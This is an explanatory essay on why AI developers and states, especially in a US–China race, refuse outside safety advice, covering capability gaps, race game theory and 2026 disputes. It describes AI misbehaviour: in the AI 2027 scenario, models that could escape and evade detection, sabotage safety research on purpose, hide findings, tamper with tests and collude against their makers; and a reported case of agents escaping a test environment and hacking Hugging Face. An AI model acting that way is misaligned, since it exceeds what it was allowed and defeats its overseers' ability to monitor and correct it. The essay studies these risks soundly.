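# Refused safety advice in an AI race, and how rivalry between the United States and China shapes the answer

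## What does it mean to refuse safety advice in an AI race?

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Some competitors discover safety problems along the way, such as a kind of system that misleads its testers or a training method that instils unintended goals. A competitor gives safety advice when it shares such a finding with rivals and recommends that they test longer, hold a system back or redesign it. Rivals can refuse, and one that is behind has an obvious reason to, because following the advice takes time. The two main competitors today are the United States, which is ahead, and China.

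Suppose an American AI company finds that a new class of models behaves well in tests but badly elsewhere. It concludes that nobody can yet trust such models and recommends that everyone building them do six months of extra testing. A Chinese company is seven months behind and about to train models of the same class. If only the Chinese company follows the advice, it will be thirteen months behind. If only the American company does, the gap will shrink to one month. With Beijing's approval, the Chinese company politely declines the advice and goes ahead without the extra testing.

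In this story the American company is the leader, with the most capable AI, and the Chinese company is the laggard, behind but still able to compete. The same terms apply to states. Analysts usually measure the capability gap between the two in months, by how long ago the leader's best model was about as good as the laggard's best model is now. The six months of testing are the safety cost, which is whatever a developer gives up for safety. Besides time, that can be performance or compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI.

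How reluctant the laggard is to accept a delay for safety depends on the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to finish first than second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On that view, second place is worth nothing. James Fearon rates it higher. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state with an enormous AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a rival that has nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, a laggard can survive losing. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, whether or not it is true, so a government that shares Trump's view will be very reluctant to accept a six-month delay.

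Governments and independent scientists can give safety advice, as developers can. Governments also advise foreign companies. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved building working software exploits, and that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. Among proposals for a role for scientists, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of AI safety experts whose approval states would need before they relaxed a joint limit on AI training.

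The party that refuses may be a company, a government, or a government acting for its companies. A company might want to test for longer while its government wants speed, or a government might accept the advice but fail to make its companies follow it. The party that refuses may also be ahead in the race. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025, the plot depends on whether the leader will slow down when its model looks untrustworthy and China is close behind.

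### Why a rival's accident is everyone's problem

Loss of control is any situation in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and nobody can stop it. With today's weaker systems, the damage may be local. The serious worry is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields, because the harm from losing control of it would spread beyond the state that built it. By contrast, when a munitions plant blows up, its owner bears most of the loss and a rival may welcome it, so a state has little reason to teach an enemy how to store explosives.

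Rendall and colleagues discuss loss of control alongside two more familiar dangers of an arms race, that a state may lose the race and that the race may start a war. If a state loses the race, a rival wins, but there may be no winner if a superintelligence escapes human control. They write that the superintelligence "might itself become the hierarch", taking the dominant position that the racing state had wanted.

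The leader therefore has a selfish reason to make its rival safer, and might give away knowledge that it would normally keep secret. Its own caution cannot protect it from its rival's models. An American company that tests for six months makes its own models safer but does nothing about an untested Chinese model. Likewise, a laggard that waits alone accepts the full delay and is still exposed to whatever risk the leader is running.

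All this matters only to someone who thinks superintelligence is coming and might be uncontrollable. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade. Sceptics remain, and a government that listens to them will see an ordinary technology race in which its rival's accidents are not its concern.

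### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

That estimate dates from early 2026, and later ones fall on either side of it. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. It then judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July, still trailed the American frontier, though Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said it had "reset the AI race overnight". *China's Adversarial AI Distillation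 of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy group SCSP, gives Kimi K3 158 points on Epoch's index against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points come to roughly four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Kimi K3*, said the lag was at least four months and guessed six.

Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by the middle of September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A gap of five points out of 163 is also about 3 per cent, and how many months it represents depends on how fast scores are rising. The newest figure suggests a wider gap. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's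 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. A lag of half a year or somewhat more seems a fair estimate, with a wide margin either way.

A single number of months also hides how much the gap varies by task. Kimi K3 ranked first in a test of front-end coding (the part of a website that users see), but The Decoder reported that it solved about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model's hacking ability significantly below that of the newest frontier models.

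The gap between models depends as much on the choice of test as on the subject. On a public set of school mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 97.8 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 98.7. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, the scores were 41.7 and 78.0. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern for open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models, which include the leading Chinese ones, trailed closed models by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private tests.

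A lag of one month also represents a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. It later found that open-weight models in 2026 trailed closed ones by four months on average, and by eight points. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take seven months to gain eight points, so it seems to have sped up again. A developer that is behind can now reduce its lag in months without narrowing the gap in capability.

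CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, so its largest omission is the models that nobody outside a company has seen. If the American developer in the opening case held its new model back for six months of tests, figures like these would show a shrinking American lead, even though the model already existed. Chinese officials would have to guess at it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about who is ahead and by how much.

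### The gap in compute

The gap between the United States and China is larger in compute than in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Feith, in a 2026 Hudson Institute analysis, says Nvidia's best chips have five to eight times the power of Huawei's and thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes China's compute deficit to export controls, the rules that bar sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.

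If ten times the compute is worth one to two years, Chinese models should be further behind than they are. Anthropic attributes the smaller gap to loopholes in the export controls and to large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, and this account suits its interests. SCSP, which is no friendlier to Beijing, also recognises Chinese engineering gains and concedes that benchmark data cannot distinguish them from the effects of distillation. Under either explanation, compute is the laggard's scarcest resource, so a safety measure that uses compute will hurt the laggard more than the leader.

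### Belief, cost and trust

Outsiders see only that the Chinese company, which is behind in the race, has declined the advice. Its refusal depends on at least three questions, which people who argue about refusals tend to conflate: whether the company believes the advice, whether following it would set the company back too far, and whether it trusts the source.

Belief here means belief in the danger itself, and a government can worry a great deal about AI without believing in loss of control. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the country's political security, and named Claude and GPT as tools that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws. As ABC News reports it, his warning concerns hostile people who use AI, so advice about systems that escape their own makers addresses a different fear. Finke expects the expert council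 to face the same problem, since one state may care more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI, and all of them may turn out more or less cautious than the experts. States that strongly believe in a danger will accept intrusive measures, and Finke's example is nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more, and states that feared such a war later let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities.

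Whether the laggard can follow safety advice without losing much ground depends mostly on what the advice is. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the tests American safety bills then required would cost about $25 million, or 0.1 per cent of a training run costing perhaps $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told the essay's author that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 per cent instead. Likely future demands might add another 1 per cent. An American lead of ten to one in compute would then become 9.8 to one, which is hardly a reason to refuse such advice.

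But those figures describe the leader. A laggard with a tenth of the budget would pay ten times the share of it for the same tests, and perhaps 10 per cent of its training costs if the costs of staff and delay did not shrink with the budget. Waiting six months would also nearly double a seven-month gap. A laggard could fully accept the American finding and still decline to wait, particularly if it doubted that the leader would wait too.

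A laggard may also refuse advice because it doesn't trust the adviser. The leader gains when the laggard slows down, whether or not the danger is real, and the laggard often cannot check whether the leader would have given the same advice without any danger. CAISI tested the safeguards on GLM-5.2 with private question sets, with good reason, since public questions lose their value as tests. But this means Z.ai cannot simply repeat the tests and has to take the word of a rival's government. Anthropic's calls for caution raise a similar problem, because it has also written that lack of compute is what holds Chinese labs back and that they stay close through loopholes and copying. Advice is easier to trust when the adviser accepts the same delay. If the American developer stops its own work for six months and lets others verify that it has stopped, its warning is more convincing than any report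 it could send.

The three kinds of refusal call for different remedies. Better evidence may persuade a doubter, but it won't help a company that already agrees and cannot spare the chips. Money or borrowed methods may help that company, but one that distrusts the giver will see them as a trap. Those who refuse also seldom give their real reason. A government that cannot risk waiting may instead say that the science is unsettled, and so may one that distrusts Washington.

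## Why would a state or a developer ignore safety advice from outside?

The Chinese company in the opening case declined to wait because waiting would nearly double its gap. The American company might refuse advice too, if someone told it to stop while a rival was a few months behind. One short argument covers both:

1. Solving a safety problem does not make anyone use the solution.
2. Using the solution costs time, compute or performance.
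3. The people who decide are under pressure from a rival.
4. So they may ignore the advice, whether they are ahead or behind.

An outside adviser here means one with no vote on whether to follow the advice. This includes foreign governments, independent evaluators and, very often, a company's own safety team.

### How good is the argument?

A safety technique only helps if developers use it. The essay *Reshaping the AI Industry* asks what would happen if someone found a trick that solved alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) but added 10 per cent to the compute needed for training. The essay argues that developers probably wouldn't all adopt it. Some might ignore it. Others might promise to use it once their models became dangerous, then misjudge when that was, and so fail to follow the advice in time without ever having refused it. The essay also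 suggests that real solutions would be messy and need adjusting for each new kind of model, so a developer would have to choose safety again with every large training run.

Some safety measures are a much greater burden than others. A leader in the race can easily afford tests that add 1 per cent to the price of a training run, but a six-month delay would be a serious burden. Some fixes make a model more useful, so a developer gains by adopting them. If the claim that safety is a burden is meant to cover all advice, it is therefore the weakest step in the argument and the best one to challenge.

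Pressure from a rival depends on how close the rival is. A leader that is two years ahead can spend six months on tests at little risk, but the American company in the opening case would lose most of its lead in that time. (The next section covers formal race models, which make this relationship exact.) Pressure also leads executives to want stronger proof of danger before they stop, because they have more to lose by stopping, and early evidence about a new AI system is seldom strong. But a company with no competitor might still ignore a warning, out of overconfidence or because it wants the revenue, so rivalry doesn't explain every case of ignored advice.

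It concludes only that the decision-makers may ignore advice. They are most likely to do so when following it would mean giving up a lot, the evidence is ambiguous and a rival is close.

### OpenBrain and DeepCent

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) combines all three conditions in one story. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research. Its Chinese rival DeepCent starts about six months behind and steals one of OpenBrain's models to catch up.

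OpenBrain gets early warnings and works around each of them. In January 2027 its safety team reports that a model called Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection. The company keeps the model from the public but continues to use it for research. It has promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the institute sees nothing. Outside evaluators get a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, one week before its release. They find that with some extra training it can guide amateurs through designing a bioweapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway and relies on the safeguards on its own servers. On whether the models have unintended goals, the company holds that current methods seem to work and that doubters must prove otherwise.

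In the scenario *AI 2027*, signs emerge in September 2027 that the newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research. It does better at some safety tasks when random noise is added to its internal activity, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes also detect a lot of internal activity related to deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, return to its predecessor and design a more transparent model. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese developer DeepCent is only two months behind. After someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government and the company set up a joint committee, which hears the same arguments and votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

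In the scenario's race ending, the vote is 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Staff apply quick fixes until the warning signs go away, and the company ignores the safety team's later memos as it did the earlier ones. DeepCent then slips to three months behind. China's leader, whose own safety researchers have frightened him, offers large concessions in return for a joint pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them. The lead was too small to allow a pause when it was two months, but an extra month was enough to make a pause look unnecessary. A leader that reasons this way will never find a good moment to stop, whatever the gap. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned. The two systems make a deal against their makers' interests, and the successor they design together kills nearly everyone in 2030.

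In the slowdown ending, public anger and the committee's own fears lead it to vote 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times the expertise it had, and they establish that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries. The replacement model, Safer-1, is easier to monitor, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December 2027 the United States has lost its lead. OpenBrain recovers because the government has made five trailing American companies sell it most of their compute, which gives it a fivefold advantage over China.

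DeepCent has no such margin. It knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects its own model has the same fault, but it doesn't heed the warning because slowing down would put it further behind. Instead it looks for a quick fix that barely reduces performance, and picks one that seems plausible to everyone in the room. The fix fails. In June 2028 American diplomats offer to prove that DeepCent's next model is misaligned, if they may examine its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Chinese leaders suspect a trick because the offer comes from a rival, and they refuse. The Americans then design tests for China to run in its own data centres. The tests find no misalignment, perhaps because the suspect model has tampered with the results. By then it may be in charge of security at those data centres.

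Since this is fiction, Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the votes. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. One of their takeaways is that an international race will lead to cutting corners on safety. The story shows that the argument is coherent, but it can't show how often a real committee would vote to carry on. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters checked their predictions and found reality moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario. That is a good result for a technology forecast, but it is little evidence of how a real committee would vote.

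*AI 2027 Response* objects that *AI 2027* reduces the race to two developers, when several large American companies are likely to stay in it. AI Futures, which wrote the original scenario, has since addressed this objection in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two American competitors trail OpenBrain by one month. OpenBrain's nearest rivals are then domestic, and the US government could in principle make all three companies follow the same safety advice, though it would still have no such power over DeepCent, the Chinese developer.

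### Two racing developers or one careful one?

Readers of the scenario have argued over whether two racing developers are more dangerous than one careful developer. In one forum reply, p is the chance that a developer in a race produces a misaligned AI, and q is the chance that a careful developer with no competitors does so. In the race ending, the two countries' AIs design a joint successor, which is misaligned because both of them are. If one aligned AI would have been enough to make the successor aligned, and the two developers fail independently of each other, then the chance of disaster in a race is p², and the race is more dangerous only if p² is greater than q.

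Suppose p is 0.3. Two racers both fail with a probability of 0.09, so one careful developer with a q of 0.1 is slightly more dangerous than the race. If p is 0.9, the racers both fail with a probability of 0.81, and a careful developer is safer as long as q is below that. In general, a careful developer is safer than the race only if caution cuts its risk by more than a fraction of 1 − p, which is 70 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. According to the forum reply, the scenario assumes that p is close to 1 and q close to zero, and on those numbers caution is easily the safer choice. Someone who thinks that each racing developer is fairly safe can reach the opposite conclusion from the same calculation.

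Having no rivals does not ensure a low q either. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a commenter who signs as S.K. imagines that every American AI company has disappeared, leaving DeepCent with a monopoly. S.K. argues that DeepCent would probably still try to automate its research and might still build a misaligned AI.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. Rivals use similar training methods and could easily make the same mistake. In the scenario, DeepCent builds on a stolen American model, and real Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models. If ρ is the correlation between the two failures, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.195, about twice the risk from the careful developer. With ρ at 1, the chance is p, so the second developer adds no protection.

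The assumption that one good system can make up for a bad one may also be wrong. If a single misaligned superintelligence can cause the disaster alone, for instance by releasing a pathogen, the risk is the chance that at least one of the two developers fails. If each fails with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)², or 0.51 when p is 0.3. Any careful developer whose probability of failure, q, is below p is therefore safer than the race.

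| Risk for each racing developer (p) | Both fail, independently | Both fail, correlation 0.5 | At least one fails, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.195 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.99 |

Adding developers widens the gap between the two results. With four independent racers at a p of 0.3, the chance that all of them fail is below 0.01, and the chance that at least one fails is 0.76. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether good AI can restrain bad AI. It can in the slowdown ending, where only China's superintelligence is misaligned, and humanity survives because the American system is stronger and can bargain with the Chinese one.

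But a leader that slows down alone does not create a monopoly, because its rival is still racing. *AI 202X*, another online scenario, describes how this could leave the careful side with a weak aligned AI and the other side with a powerful misaligned one. If the weak system cannot hold the strong one in check, the chance of disaster is the rival's p, which is 0.3, compared with 0.09 if both had raced. On these assumptions, a leader that ignored advice to stop would be making the whole world safer. This is probably the most respectable reason it could give. The argument requires that the two systems fail independently, that one aligned system can prevent disaster, and that p is fairly low. With p at 0.9, racing would lower the risk only from 0.90 to 0.81.

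### Disputes in 2026

In the best documented dispute of 2026, the US government refused a developer's limits on military use of its AI. Anthropic let the military use its Claude models, but its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on the court's opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

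The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Eastman's *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026), which favours the government, puts the central point more broadly, saying that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need for evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

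Anthropic has done better in California, where a federal court found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic's case there, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

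The dispute supports the argument's conclusion better than its reasoning. A leading state rejected limits that a developer thought important, and penalised the developer for insisting on them. But the limits concerned how people use AI and had little to do with loss of control. The department objected to a supplier having power over military operations, and it might have done so even without a rival.

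At OpenAI, the concerns came from employees. In July the company revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

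*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings. OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In an open letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three warn that talk about the firings has left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI has not given details, so outsiders cannot determine whose account is right. Even if OpenAI's is, employees who don't know what the policies prohibited may now tell evaluators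 less.

The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Both companies have since given outsiders somewhat more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. It should be harder to withhold information from these evaluators than it was from the British institute in *AI 2027*. However, they have no vote, and each company still decides what to do about a warning. The evaluators' strongest means of influence is publication. In the scenario,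 too, the safety team's case reached a government committee only after it had reached a newspaper.

Some people at the leading companies accept most of the argument but conclude that they cannot slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collected their appeals after the Hugging Face break-in. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, though he thinks Anthropic is trying its best. They want governments, rivals or other institutions to restrain the whole field. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, and his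 colleagues had already called for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.

The Trump administration's answer was close to the argument's third step. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters". On this view, no evidence about American models could justify an American pause, because China would still not pause.

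There are reasons to discount the developers' appeals for a general slowdown. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, told followers that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards no government has yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. It also paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, so a developer under pressure can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals. But a company that asks for a general slowdown while fighting compulsory audits is itself refusing some outside advice.

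### Does safety help a developer win?

The best reply to the argument is that unsafe AI is also unreliable, so a developer that wants to win will adopt safety methods in its own interest. A model that goes wrong in unfamiliar situations is both dangerous and bad at the work it was trained to do. *Reshaping the AI Industry* takes this view, though it also expresses doubt that the field would adopt a costly solution. It favors safety research that improves performance slightly more than ordinary research does, because developers would adopt it without persuasion.

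Public opinion may have the same effect. A company's board or a government would be reluctant to release a system that many experts thought had a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity. If developers need broad agreement that a system is safe before they can deploy it, the first to earn that agreement has a large advantage. A government that cared only about beating China would then have good reason to fund alignment research.

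Self-interest probably leads developers to fix the faults that customers notice, but it works less well on faults that help a system succeed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get information they needed for a task, so in a narrow sense they were doing their job. Agent-4 in the fictional scenario *AI 2027* is a more extreme case. Its training rewards success and the appearance of honesty, and it excels at nearly everything its makers can measure. Public reluctance also matters little if a system's most valuable use is inside the company. In the same scenario, OpenBrain never needed anyone's approval to set Agent-2 to work on AI research.

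A buyer may also think that safety restrictions make a system less reliable. The Pentagon considered Claude risky to depend on because of Anthropic's restrictions. A customer that wants a system to carry out every lawful order will rate it lower if it refuses any of them.

The reply is right about part of the advice, since methods that make an AI system more dependable for its users should spread on their own. It applies much less to advice to wait, or to warnings about a fault that has not yet hurt the product. A developer that delays for six months still loses that time to its rivals, however reliable its model is afterwards.

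## Does falling behind make a state cut safety?

In the simplest model of an AI race, two equal states each decide once whether to follow or skip a safety recommendation, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, in invented units. The other state's values are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Rival follows the advice | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
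| State follows the advice | 5 | 1 |
| State skips it | 7 | 4 |

If the rival follows the advice, skipping it raises the state's payoff from 5 to 7. If the rival skips it, doing the same raises the state's payoff from 1 to 4. So the state does better by skipping the advice whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both skip the advice and get 4, when they could each have had 5 by following it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who think an AI race is bound to be reckless usually have something like it in mind.

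The conclusion assumes that the states cannot watch each other or make binding promises. It also assumes that skipping the advice makes a state much more likely to win, that winning is worth more to it than the added risk of disaster, and that both states agree on how large that risk is. Finally, it assumes that neither state is ahead, so finding out whether falling behind makes a state less careful requires a different model, in which one state leads the other.

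### Hostile rivals and capable laggards

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of this kind in 2016, in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, teams differ in capability, and each chooses on a sliding scale how much safety to give up for speed. According to Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the chance of disaster in the model depends on the teams' research capability, how hostile they are to each other and what they know. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that their own model matches the earlier one in two ways. States that are nearly level are the most tempted to cut corners. When the gap is wide and the danger serious, the leader has room to be careful and the state behind gains little by rushing. On this account, a close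 race is more dangerous than an uneven one, and a state that falls further behind should become more careful.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, conclude that being behind can lead a state to deploy a risky technology before it has learned how to limit the risks. The laggard takes this gamble to try to win if the rivals are very hostile and it is fairly close behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up. In a very hostile race, the shared danger falls when the laggard draws level.

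A calculation much simpler than their model shows why hostility and closeness both matter. Score a win as 0, a disaster as −1 and a defeat as −e, where e lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the state minds losing. Suppose a laggard that waits is certain to lose, and so gets −e. If it gambles, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d and otherwise loses. The gamble is worth −d − (1 − w − d)e, which is better than −e whenever e is greater than d/(w + d).

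Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, while gambling gives it a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 15 per cent chance of disaster. It gambles if it thinks defeat is at least a third as bad as disaster. If its chance of winning is only 3 per cent, it gambles only if it thinks defeat is at least five-sixths as bad. A laggard that has caught up has less reason to gamble, because waiting no longer means certain defeat.

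The Chinese company in the opening case could get within a month of the lead by skipping the tests, so it was close enough for a gamble to make sense. Whether it would gamble depends on e, which someone who shares President Trump's view of second place will put close to 1, and someone who accepts Fearon's point that a nuclear-armed state can survive losing will put much lower.

A state that is behind can act only on its estimate of the gap. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams run greater risks when they know more about their rivals' progress. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that states compete less when they discover a wide gap, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover a narrow one. On balance, they consider a race with public information less risky than one in which each state knows only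 its own capability, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

Mistakes about the gap can be dangerous too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note from earlier work that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A state that learns it is far behind may give up the race. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from about four months to nine. A Chinese government that believed it was four months behind might think that skipping one round of tests would put it ahead, while one that believed it was nine months behind might see no point in skipping them.

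### When equal rivals can stop

Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, go back to two identical countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Abraham and colleagues show that the prisoner's dilemma is only one of two games the countries may be playing.

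Let A be the value of finishing first and B the value of finishing second. Let x, which is below one half, be the chance that a careful country beats one that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both face an expected harm c from misuse, loss of control and war. A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is greater than c, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, where it is stable for both to be careful and also stable for both to accelerate.

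The opening table fits this formula with A at 9, B at 1, x at one in eight and c at 1. The gain from accelerating is then 0.375 × 8, or 3, which is three times the cost. Suppose both governments become more worried about disaster and c rises to 4. Following the advice together is still worth 5 to each, but skipping it alone is now worth only 4, so neither has a reason to skip it if the other follows. But a state that expects its rival to skip the advice should still skip it too, because skipping is then worth 1 and following the advice alone is worth −2.

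In this model a country should always match a rival that accelerates, however large c is, because the model makes the debatable assumption that two reckless countries are no more dangerous than one. Once a rival has accelerated, a country can't reduce the harm by being cautious itself. If a second reckless developer does add to the danger, a frightened government could have good reason to stay careful even when its rival doesn't. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility among the extensions they would like to see.

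They also let the countries choose again in every round until somebody builds AGI. Caution can then be stable even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as it earns more than acceleration in the rounds before AGI arrives. With the numbers in the opening table, careful development has to earn about 0.22 units more per round if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, and 2 units more if the chance is 50 per cent. So restraint becomes harder to keep up as AGI gets closer. It is also unclear why the careful country would earn more before then, unless haste causes accidents that put customers off.

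The RAND study does not cover competitors that have fallen behind, so it does not support the claim that China must cut safety because it is behind.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues bring the lagging state back into the model. States can either race or pause, and a catastrophe can be worse than defeat. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while pausing carries none. One of the states still wins when both pause, so pausing here means developing as carefully as possible. A state improves its chance of winning if it races while its rival pauses. The two states' choices depend mostly on how wide the gap is and how bad they think losing control would be.

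Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states fear catastrophe so much that they pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, they would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to, as in RAND's coordination game. In Subversion, the leader follows its own advice and pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard refuses that advice and races because the pause is its chance to overtake.

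A simplified example shows how the two states' positions produce this result. A safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −C, so C measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a win is. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, whichever state would have won. When both states pause, the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the laggard 20 per cent.

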